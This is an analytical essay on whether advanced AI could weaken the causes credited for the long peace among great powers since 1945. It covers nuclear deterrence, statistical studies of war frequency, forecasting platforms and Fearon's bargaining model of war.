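# Whether advanced AI weakens the causes that have reduced great-power war since 1945

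## The absence of great-power war since 1945 and its proposed causes

The long peace is the near absence of direct war between great powers since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union were armed rivals for more than four decades but never went to war with each other, and the United States and Russia have not done so since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Scholars have credited nuclear weapons, trade, the spread of democracy and several other causes, but still disagree about which mattered. Artificial intelligence (AI) could alter some of these causes. It might help a state find its rival's hidden missiles, change what an invader gains from captured territory, or shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. It might also help leaders check an alarm before they act on it, or help inspectors confirm that a treaty partner is complying.

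### The record

A great power is one of the few states able to fight any other state in a major war. Lists of great powers differ, but researchers usually use the one from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816. At the end of the twentieth century, that list had seven members: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan (Siverson and Ward, 2002, *The Long Peace*). The project had added China in 1950 and restored Germany and Japan in 1991.

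A definition of war also needs a threshold, commonly 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes small clashes. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, when both states had nuclear weapons, yet Siverson and Ward count the two states as at peace in every year since 1950.

Korea is much harder to leave out. Between 1950 and 1953 Chinese troops fought American, British and French forces there. If China was already a great power, this was a great-power war and the long peace began only in 1953. J. David Singer, who founded the Correlates of War project, doubted that China was a great power before the war, and he confined his account of the peace to a narrower group of states. Siverson and Ward reasonably object that this group was in practice the two superpowers and their European allies, and that the criteria seem to change until the peace is as long as the argument requires.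 China had no nuclear weapons in 1950, so Korea does not count against the claim that nuclear-armed states avoid war with one another, but it does count against any wider claim that a nuclear arsenal protects a state's troops from attack wherever they are.

The name "long peace" comes from the American historian John Lewis Gaddis. In a 1986 article, which International Policy Digest quotes, he wrote that the Cold War had produced the longest period of stability among great powers that the century had known. He meant stable relations among the strongest states, not a peaceful world, and he himself asked whether calling this "peace" stretched the word. *An assessment of Gaddis' suggestion that MAD secured a 'long peace'* (Macleod, 2011) cites a count of 30 wars and 251 international crises in the period. Statisticians still dispute whether so long a run without great-power war is more than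 luck.

### The proposed causes

Each of the main explanations works through some variable that leaders weigh or perceive. AI can affect the cause only by moving that variable.

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the potential attacker expect failure or losses that outweigh the gains. Nuclear deterrence depends on expected retaliation. The threat is convincing only if a state has a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A rival that believed it could destroy those weapons on the ground and at sea, in a disarming strike, would have much less to fear. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by shooting first, however bitter the quarrel, and each can wait out an alarm. Robert Jervis's *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) attributes the superpowers' caution to the scale of the destruction, the fact that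 neither side could escape it, and its speed, since it could all happen within days or even hours. A risk of escalation (an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict) that leaders cannot fully control is enough to hold them back, even if they are not sure that a clash would end in such destruction.

Another explanation is that conquest brings too little gain for the losses and effort it requires. An invader has to seize territory, hold it and get something out of it, and a modern economy yields little without the cooperation of the people who run it. The political scientist John Mueller gave the example of the United States and Canada in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). American forces could invade with little fear of military punishment, but they would have to occupy a vast country full of sullen inhabitants, and the war would cause political turmoil at home.

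The argument from trade is that war would also interrupt profitable exchange, so countries have more reason to avoid war when their trade is more valuable. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, according to *Great power conflict*, a survey of the risk by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. This explanation fits the Cold War poorly, because the superpowers had few economic ties to lose. Gaddis, quoted by Macleod, thought their economic independence from each other probably helped stability. Trade is a more plausible explanation for restraint between the United States and China in recent decades.

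Arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or their use, works by reducing each side's fear of the other's forces. A government that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst. Gaddis gave considerable weight to reconnaissance satellites for this reason, noting that each superpower let the other's satellites pass overhead even though it had ways to attack them. Mueller was less impressed by formal agreements, and his example of the Great Lakes suggests that treaties may result from reduced fear more than they cause it. The United States and Britain agreed to limit warships there in 1817, but their arms competition on the lakes went on for another 45 years and faded only once they had settled their claims.

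Leaders in a confrontation also need time and information, and crisis management consists of the practices and channels that provide them. The danger of having too little of either was clear during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both countries sent up fighters. The pilot turned back before the fighters met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked President Kennedy in a letter whether the flight was a provocation.

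Democracies have almost never fought each other, and one explanation is that their leaders need the consent of the public, who would bear the burden of a war. According to 80,000 Hours, under 10% of countries were democracies in 1945 and about half are today. This peace between democracies doesn't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war, and it isn't a reason to expect that the United States and China will.

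The norm against conquest is a matter of legitimacy, and its strength depends on how far governments and publics regard seizing territory by force as unacceptable and how strongly they expect others to punish it. Attitudes to war in general have changed. Mueller noted that many prominent thinkers before 1914 described war as progressive or as a test of manhood, and he compared its later loss of standing to the decline of duelling. The norm against conquest is narrower than this general change, because a government could respect it and still go to war for other reasons.

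The last proposed cause is the distribution of power among states. In a bipolar system, two dominant states each have a single serious rival to watch, which leaves less room for miscalculation. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with this view, later gave more weight to nuclear weapons, as Jervis pointed out. The timing is also a problem. The peace outlasted bipolarity, and Macleod reports Richard Ned Lebow's objection that in the tensest early years of the Cold War the Soviet Union was, by the usual measures, closer in strength to Britain than to the United States.

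Some scholars instead attribute the absence of great-power war since 1991 to American preponderance. Mueller (2020) described two versions of this view. In one, the United States supplied security to the whole world; in the other, it built the institutions and spread the prosperity and democracy that kept the peace. He rejected both in favour of a growing aversion to war. History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order* argues that a liberal world order could not have kept the peace in the first four decades after 1945 because none existed, only a cold war between two opposed powers.

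### Mueller's dissent

Most of these explanations can coexist, but the sharpest dispute is over whether nuclear weapons were necessary to prevent great-power war. Mueller argued that the postwar world might well have been much the same if nobody had built the bomb. Nuclear weapons caused only a small share of the Second World War's roughly 50 million deaths, and few who remembered that war would risk another. The only states able to start a new world war after 1945 were the United States and the Soviet Union, which had won the last one and were fairly content with the result. Soviet doctrine favoured subversion and revolution over open invasion.

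Mueller argued that even a Soviet army that overran Western Europe would have faced a long war against American industry. Stalin knew how strong that industry was, because the United States had sent him more than 400,000 trucks and nearly 2,000 locomotives during the Second World War. On this account, leaders are deterred by the belief that a small war will grow into an intolerable one, and it matters little whether the intolerable war is nuclear. Mueller compared conventional war to a jump from a fifth-floor window and nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life tolerable will avoid both.

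His strongest evidence comes from outside the superpower rivalry. He found that the 48 richest countries had not fought each other since 1945, apart from minor exceptions such as the Falklands War of 1982. France and Germany, enemies for generations, had shown no sign of going to war again. Nuclear weapons do little to explain why Spain and Italy have not fought. He accepted that the weapons had some value as insurance, in case a reckless leader took over a major power or an unprecedentedly severe crisis broke out in Central Europe. He repeated his main argument thirty years later in Foreign Affairs (2018).

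Jervis accepted much of this argument. He agreed that the gains from war had fallen and that Hitler was exceptional in his willingness to gamble. But he disagreed that conventional weapons could deter war as well as nuclear weapons do. Most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War, many went on to prosper, and the Allies could reasonably say that they had won. At least one side in a conventional war can hope to gain from it, and governments will keep looking for ways to win with few losses, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel did in 1967. A slow war also leaves time to negotiate before the losses become unbearable, and nobody could count on having that time in a nuclear war. Contentment does not guarantee peace either, because one satisfied state's precautions can look like a threat to another.

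No one can rerun the period without nuclear weapons, as Mueller conceded, and an essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* calls his claim that they were irrelevant a counterfactual that nobody can prove or disprove. Nuclear weapons arrived in the year the worst war in history ended, so the memory of that war and the fear of a nuclear one influenced the same leaders at the same time. The cases that separate these two causes point in different directions. Peace among rich states without nuclear weapons supports Mueller, at least for those states. Jervis's argument is stronger for rivals, because Mueller's conventional deterrent works only while leaders expect a long war, and some leaders have expected a short war and been right. If AI revived the hope of quick victory, it could therefore weaken restraint even if nuclear weapons had been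 irrelevant.

### Grades of AI and a test for each cause

AI's effect on any of these causes depends heavily on the kind of AI. Present AI means the systems in use in 2026, including language models, which produce text and computer code, and software that identifies objects in images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed the most capable people at nearly all such tasks. "Advanced AI" covers today's most capable systems and their more capable successors, up to AGI and beyond.

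Researchers can test present AI systems in simulated crises and study their use in current wars, but for AGI and superintelligence they have to reason from theory and from earlier technologies. 80,000 Hours raises concerns about both kinds of system. One, which already applies to existing systems, is that governments may build AI into nuclear command to speed up decisions, although AI systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Another is that states may race for powerful AI because they believe it will give them an advantage over their rivals. That belief could raise tension years before anyone builds the system, even if it is wrong.

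AI weakens a cause of the peace if three things are true:

- the cause was at work in the first place;
- AI changes the variable through which it works;
- countermeasures do not restore that variable.

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles survive by staying hidden. Better detection software would weaken deterrence only if fear of those missiles was restraining the rival, the software made the submarines easier to find, and the navy that owns them could not respond with quieter engines, decoys or different patrols. AI cannot weaken the effect of bipolarity today, because bipolarity ended with the Cold War. Conversely, AI strengthens a cause if the cause is at work, AI improves the condition it depends on, and rivals do not cancel the improvement.

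War might not follow even if AI weakened one of these causes. Mueller thought that the peace had redundant causes, and he compared a shift in the military balance to a millionaire's gain or loss of $1,000. But redundancy protects best when the causes fail independently. AI could affect detection, decision time and the profits of conquest in the same decade, so if one cause weakened, we could be less confident that the others remained strong.

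## What war statistics can show

How much AI could weaken the long peace depends partly on how much was restraining the great powers to begin with. If wars between them have always been rare, eighty years without one might be luck. Researchers have looked for an answer in the records of past wars, but great-power wars are too few for most statistical tests, and wars in general vary so much in size that a single one can dominate two centuries of data.

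### A few enormous wars

According to 80,000 Hours, there have been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, or roughly ten in total. To get a larger sample, most researchers count all wars between states. The Correlates of War list has 95 from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years. The median war on this list caused 8,000 battle deaths, but the mean is 334,000. A handful of very large wars account for the gap, above all the Second World War, whose nearly 17 million battle deaths are about half the total.

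Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied wars in the 1940s, thought their sizes followed a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this claim with modern methods and found that it held for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α at about 1.53. At that value, wars above a given size become only about 3.4 times rarer when that size is multiplied by ten. When α is below 2, the average size does not converge as more wars are counted, because some wars are large enough to change it substantially.

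A few decades without a very large war can lead people to conclude wrongly that such wars have ended. Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might wrongly conclude that there were no more giants.

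Richardson also thought that wars broke out at random and at a constant average rate, a pattern mathematicians call a Poisson process. If so, the chance of a new war this year is the same whether the last one began two years ago or fifty.

### How surprising the peace is

The same assumption gives a rough measure of how surprising the long peace is. Suppose great-power wars come once in 40 years on average, so each year has a 2.5% chance of one. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without a war is then 0.975^81, or about 13%, which is low but not low enough to dismiss luck. If such wars came once in 20 years, the chance would be 0.95^81, or under 2%, and luck would be a poor explanation.

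So the answer depends on the earlier rate of war, which depends on which wars a historian counts. At two wars per century, the chance of 81 peaceful years is about 19%. If the Korean War counts, the peace has lasted only 73 years, and the chances in the example rise to about 16% and 2.4%. Statisticians usually reject an explanation that had less than a 5% chance of producing what happened. By that standard, 81 years of peace rule out only average rates above about one war every 27 years.

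The peace is still evidence of a lower risk, though not very strong evidence. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 2% and 0.4% were equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of nearly 80%, because 81 peaceful years are almost four times as likely under it.

Hindsight complicates this calculation. People noticed the period after 1945 because it was long, and over several centuries at least one long gap between great-power wars is likely to occur by chance. But there is also an independent reason to start counting in 1945, because nuclear weapons were first used that year.

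### Tests for a decline in war

Clauset addressed the problem of hindsight by simulating alternative histories with a stationary model, in which the rules that generate wars never change. Each simulation kept the 95 historical starting dates but picked the size of each war at random from the real sizes. He defined large wars as the top quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten of these began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

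The model often produced similarly dramatic changes. The probability of a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003 was 62%, and the probability of one as violent as 1914–39 was 11%. Clauset then calculated that the post-war rate would have to continue for about another 100 years before it could be distinguished from luck. Even with no large wars anywhere after 2003, this would have taken only a few decades less. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since passed the threshold for a large war.

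Clauset acknowledges that any test is weak with so few large wars, so his result doesn't show that the risk of war stayed the same. He concludes only that if the underlying process changed, it did not change dramatically. How peaceful the decades after 1940 look also depends heavily on the period they are compared with. By his figures, there were nine large wars from 1823 to 1913, about one every ten years, and the decades after 1940 were only slightly more peaceful than that.

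Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer and rougher record. They collected 565 events between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. At first sight the data implied an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore converted each death toll y into a new value z:

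z = L − H × log((H − y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population. For wars of ordinary size, z is almost the same as y, but it grows without limit as y approaches H. Using z let them apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series, and then convert the results back. They estimated that the true average size of a war is at least 1.5 times the average in the records, because the records are unlikely to contain the worst that could happen. They found no trend in the timing of large wars over the last 500 years, for which the data are better.

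Many of these death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb repeated their calculations with tolls picked at random from such ranges, and say that their results would hold even if a third of the data were missing. But they had not published their dataset, as a later team of critics noted, which made the work harder to check.

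In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted how often two states used force against each other, rather than how many people died. He compared this count with the number of pairs of states that were close enough or powerful enough to fight, and found no long decline in the rate. It was higher during the Cold War than in any other period since the early nineteenth century except the world wars, and it fell only when the Cold War ended. He also found no point since 1815 at which wars became significantly less deadly.

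One problem with Braumoeller's comparison is that the Correlates of War project counted a country as a state before 1920 only if it had diplomatic missions with Britain and France. Its list for 1816 has 23 members, almost all European, and Europe was then entering an unusually calm period after the Napoleonic Wars. He was in effect comparing a calm Europe with the whole of the later world, which could hide a real decline in war.

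The studies that do find a change used a different method. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that puts wars in order of their starting dates and looks for points where the distribution of sizes shifts, so they did not have to choose a date in advance. A penalty for each extra break stops the algorithm from splitting the series endlessly. They first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. One of the two best penalties tended to find many breaks where there were none, so they trusted only breaks that both penalties produced.

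Fagan and colleagues found two breaks in the Correlates of War data, with civil and colonial wars included. One came around 1910, just before the First World War, and the other around 1950, just after the Second. Other versions of the data added breaks in the 1830s and in 1994. The method found no break in wars between non-state groups, which suggests it does not find breaks everywhere. The dates are less certain, because rescaling one dataset as Cirillo and Taleb suggest pointed to a break in 1936 instead of 1913. Fagan and colleagues read their result as support for the long peace, but mainly because the years from 1910 to 1950 were so violent.

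van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, analysed 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. He treated each year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point and estimated the probability that wars above a given size made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards. With the raw death tolls, the average probability of a decline never exceeded 37%. (One of his nine size classes includes every war in the data, so it can never show a decline. Without it the peak would still be only about 42%.) When he divided deaths by world population, the probability passed 66%, his threshold for calling a decline likely, for turning points from 1940 onwards. The most likely turning point was 1947.

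### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by population. Deaths per head approximate an individual's risk of dying in battle, which has probably fallen. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. He also says that dividing by population assumes that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. His objection is strong when the question is what caused the long peace. A larger population does not make leaders more cautious, so a falling death rate per head is weak evidence that anything is restraining them.

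The researchers also set different standards of proof. Clauset starts by assuming that nothing changed and would reject that assumption only if the post-war record fell outside 95% of his simulations. Van Weezel estimates how probable a decline is and calls it likely at 66% or more, so modest evidence of a decline can meet van Weezel's standard but not Clauset's.

None of these tests isolates great-power war. Clauset's large wars include the one between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, and the other datasets include civil wars. A steady worldwide total could therefore hide a decline in war among the strongest states. Clauset suggests that peace among the mostly European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The tests do show that the first half of the twentieth century was exceptionally violent, so anyone who compares the long peace only with those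 decades will overestimate how much has changed.

### Nuclear weapons and pairs of states

Researchers can also get a larger sample by treating each pair of states in each year as a separate case and comparing pairs with and without nuclear weapons. Robert Rauchhaus did this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war with each other, but that war and lesser clashes were more likely when only one state in the pair had nuclear weapons.

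Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged both results about war in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). The earlier work, they noted, implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Ordinary regressions produce figures of that size when a category contains no wars, because a larger estimated effect always fits the data better. With methods better suited to such sparse data, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war between nuclear pairs and other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller attributed the additional conflict to states widening their interests after they acquire nuclear weapons.

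Nuclear weapons could have an effect even if a study finds "no significant difference". The nine states that now have nuclear weapons form only 36 pairs, and many of these, such as Britain and France, have little to fight about. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, and the number of wars between nuclear states is one or zero depending on whether a researcher counts that small conflict as a war. States also tend to acquire nuclear weapons because they have dangerous rivals, so nuclear pairs might have fought more often than other pairs if they had not acquired the weapons. A simple comparison would then underestimate the weapons' effect.

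Rauchhaus's estimate is too extreme to take literally, and Bell and Miller's result is consistent with either a large effect or none. Both studies also record only whether a state has nuclear weapons, but AI is more likely to affect whether those weapons would survive an attack.

### What a change in risk would look like

Suppose that the yearly risk of great-power war is 1% and that AI doubles it to 2%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one war rises from 18% to 33%. This increase would be very harmful but hard to detect, because the chance of 20 years without a war would still be 67%. Someone who initially thought AI was equally likely to have doubled the risk or left it unchanged should still consider the doubling 45% likely after 20 years of peace, and only about 65% likely if there had been at least one war in that time. Rejecting a yearly risk of 2% at the usual 5% significance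 level would require almost 150 years of unbroken peace.

An improvement would be just as hard to see. If better warning systems or easier inspections halved the annual risk to 0.5%, the chance of war over 20 years would fall to about 10%, and peace would again be the most likely outcome.

The apparent stability of war statistics through past technological change gives little assurance about AI. Clauset finds it a mystery that the pattern of wars looks so stable despite huge changes in population, trade, communications and weapons since 1823. If railways, aircraft and nuclear missiles did not clearly change these statistics, AI might not either. But a test that needs another century to confirm the long peace could easily miss a doubling of the risk of the rarest and worst wars. To learn in time whether AI is raising or lowering the risk, researchers will have to track the factors it would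 affect, such as the survival of nuclear forces or the time leaders have to decide.

### Forecasts of great-power war

Forecasters can take such things into account, but nobody can check their accuracy on events this rare. The 80,000 Hours survey starts from the historical rate of great-power war, allows for the possibility that such wars have become less likely, and gets a 45% chance of one by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, that implies 22% by 2050. The survey's overall judgement is higher, at about one in three before 2050.

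Many other forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its most popular question on the subject is *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, with about 3,300 forecasters. To count, a war must involve countries with more than 30% of world output or more than half of the world's population, and kill more than 10 million people. The forecast was 20% in March 2023, 25% in early June 2026 and 22% in early September 2026. The September 2026 figure is equivalent to about 1% a year.

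Two narrower questions are TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) and Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021). Their forecasts were 17% and 20% in June 2023, and both have fallen since. The site also has a question about a much smaller clash between the United States and China, which appears beside Metaculus's *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025).

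| Event | Forecast | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 (TomL) | 15% | November 2025 | 575 |
| US–Russia war before 2050 (Stevens) | 10% | October 2025 | 406 |
| At least 100 deaths in US–China armed conflict before 2050 (Metaculus) | 49% | October 2025 | 87 |

The last row shows how much the threshold matters. A collision between warships, or a few days of fighting around Taiwan, might kill 100 people without becoming a war.

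The Metaculus question *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020) defined a great-power war as any war between two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. Metaculus closed it with the answer 21 April 2024, although no war between the United States, Russia and China had begun. This was probably because Ukraine's wartime spending had taken it into the top ten, so its war with Russia met the definition. A successor question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and its 19 forecasters gave a median date of April 2045.

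Foreign-policy experts seem gloomier. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed geostrategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025 for *Welcome to 2036* (2026). According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 41.2% expected another world war within ten years. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) reported a figure of 40% from a survey a year earlier, which described such a war as a multifront conflict among great powers.

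The 41% is the share of experts who answered yes, not the probability of war. An expert who thought the chance was 30% should have answered no. The sample is also narrow. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, the experts came from the council's own network, and nearly half of them were American.

Only a few forecasts deal with AI directly. On the World War Three question, Metaculus lists "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) among the factors that increase the likelihood. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 36 forecasters put the chance at 10% in 2024, and by October 2025, 60 forecasters put it at 8%. That same month, the forecast was 30% among the 34 people who had answered a related question by the user will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*

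The 8% forecast runs to five years after AGI, which may be a much shorter period than the 22% forecast for 2050 covers, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AGI would make a world war less likely. To isolate the effect of AI, we would need a forecast that covers the same years as the 8% but assumes AGI does not arrive. The two AGI forecasts are easier to compare with each other, though both come from small groups. If they are consistent, forecasters think that even if nuclear deterrence stopped working, there would probably not be a world war within those five years.

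## When states prefer war to a bargain, and what AI changes

The record of past wars is too short to show whether AI is changing the risk, so researchers also reason about why leaders choose to fight. War is puzzling even if every leader is selfish, because it destroys lives, money and equipment, and the two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever settlement follows it. The political scientist James Fearon built a simple model of this puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). AI could make war more or less likely by changing any of the quantities in the model.

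### Why a deal usually exists

Suppose two states, A and B, are disputing something worth 1 to each, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and each side loses c in the fighting, whoever wins. On average, A gets p − c from war and B gets 1 − p − c.

They could instead split the prize, with a share x for A and the rest for B. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − c. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c, which is the same as x being less than p + c. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

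p − c < x < p + c

The splits that satisfy this condition make up the bargaining range. If A wins with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If war costs each side only 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined costs, and war always costs something, so a deal still exists.

Fearon's result holds under broad conditions, but it can fail when a leader enjoys gambling. Such a leader might prefer a 60% chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed 60% share. If a prize such as a holy city seems impossible to divide, the two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. The only obstacle would be that neither side trusts the other to accept the result if it loses.

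A change in the balance of power moves the bargaining range but does not remove it. If AI raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, with costs of 0.1 for each side, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 and stay the same width. B would have to accept a worse deal than before, but that deal would still be better for B than fighting. Even if AI made one state much stronger than its rivals, as people often worry it will, that alone would not be a reason for war in this model.

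If fighting would do each side more harm than the whole prize is worth, both prefer any split to war, even one that gives them nothing. Two states whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate are roughly in this position in most disputes. AI could reduce the expected harm if it made nuclear retaliation less certain or let machines do more of the fighting.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might go to war instead of bargaining. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the reason and the power to break it. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, adds that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin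 came up heads. On that view, AI could change the odds of war, but no one could predict which disputes would lead to it.

### Disagreement about who would win

So far both states have agreed on A's chance of winning. Now suppose that A puts it at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.6. A will accept no less than 0.7 − c, and B will give up no more than 0.6 + c. If war costs each side 0.1, A's minimum is 0.6 and B's maximum is 0.7, so they can still make a deal. If it costs each side 0.02, A demands at least 0.68 and B offers at most 0.62. No split then satisfies both, even though each state is being reasonable given what it believes.

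Two states that disagree about their relative strength can still reach a deal as long as the disagreement is smaller than what they would together lose by fighting. If AI reduced those losses, smaller mistakes about each other's strength could prevent a deal.

Differing estimates of who would win can rule out a bargain only when the sides are overconfident. If A thought its chance of winning was 0.5 and B put A's chance at 0.6, even with costs of 0.02 each they could agree on anything between 0.48 and 0.62. AI might encourage this kind of caution. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon suggests that if each side suspects the other of having hacked its military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, and this could be a mild force for peace. The situation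 would be much less peaceful if only one side could find all the intruders in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems.

Rivals can't easily settle a disagreement about their relative strength by sharing information. A weak state gets a better deal if its rival thinks it is strong, so it has a reason to exaggerate, and rivals therefore doubt strong states' claims too. A state may also need to hide the source of its strength. An army can parade a missile and still fire it later, but a cyberweapon loses much of its value once the other side learns which flaw it exploits and fixes that flaw. As military power comes to depend more on software, states will find it harder to prove their strength without weakening themselves.

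Hardware is easier to observe. The most capable AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Brundage thinks governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But they may not know who controls a particular data centre or what it is running, and better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips.

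AI could help leaders estimate a rival's strength more accurately, for example by counting vehicles in satellite images or testing thousands of versions of a campaign. In the example with costs of 0.02, a deal would become possible again if better analysis lowered A's estimate from 0.7 to 0.63. But better information for one side can also widen the gap between the two estimates. According to *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, a state that can process more information is more likely to spot windows of opportunity as well as risks. If A's software discovers a weakness in B's defences that B doesn't know about, A's estimate becomes more accurate and the disagreement grows.

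### A slow approach to AGI or a fast one

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagree about whether rapid progress towards AGI would make war less likely.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments expect it to transform military power but don't know how close their rivals are to building it. She builds on what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. A government that can't tell whether a rival's new system is for defence or attack will tend to assume the worst and expand its own forces. It may also fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She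 expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so this uncertainty could last for decades.

Kreps would rather get through this period quickly, as long as governments can observe each other's progress through published test results and the size of data centres. AGI might then reduce misunderstanding. Leaders could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to their own economy. She doesn't expect governments to share one system. She proposes that they build their own simulators but use common assumptions and formats, so that rivals' forecasts of a crisis would become more alike.

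Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because developers in a race cut corners. Companies had sometimes held back a new model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and that armed forces would then see caution as too great a disadvantage. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before any person can stop them. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The Cold War rivals had years to work out the ideas and contacts that made deterrence fairly stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

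If a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. If the approach takes only five years at the same yearly risk, the total falls to about 5%. But if the rush raises the yearly risk to 4%, the total returns to about 18%. Kreps's argument therefore works only if a faster approach does not raise the yearly risk much.

Kreps relies on transparency to prevent that, and this is the weakest part of her case. A government in a close race has more reason to hide its progress, and Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage. Her hopes for forecasting also face a difficulty, raised in the same collection by Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND (not the John Mueller who doubts that nuclear weapons were needed for peace). He expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things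 for AGI to predict, because so many factors matter and there are so few past cases to learn from.

Brundage's objection to speed is the stronger argument, at least while rivals hide what they are doing. But his remedy, common safety standards that each side can check, would also reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

### When power is shifting

Even if two states knew everything about each other, a deal could fail because one expected the other to break it later. This is most likely when one side is gaining power.

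Suppose a dispute lasts two periods and the prize is worth 1 in each. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with a lower probability, p2. War reduces each side's payoff by c, and a war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both. If the declining state fights at once, its expected payoff is therefore 2p1 − c.

If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising state makes the last offer. It has to offer only as much as its rival would expect from a war at that point, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining state therefore fights now if

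2p1 − c > 1 + max(0, p2 − c)

where "max" means the larger of the two figures in brackets.

| p1 | p2 | c | Value of war now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |

The war in the top row is a waste for both sides. The rising state expects only 0.5 from it. If it instead gave the declining state the whole prize now and kept a promise of 0.35 later, it would get 0.65 and the declining state would get 1.35. But in the second period the rising state could cut its offer to 0.2, because its rival would be too weak to refuse. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

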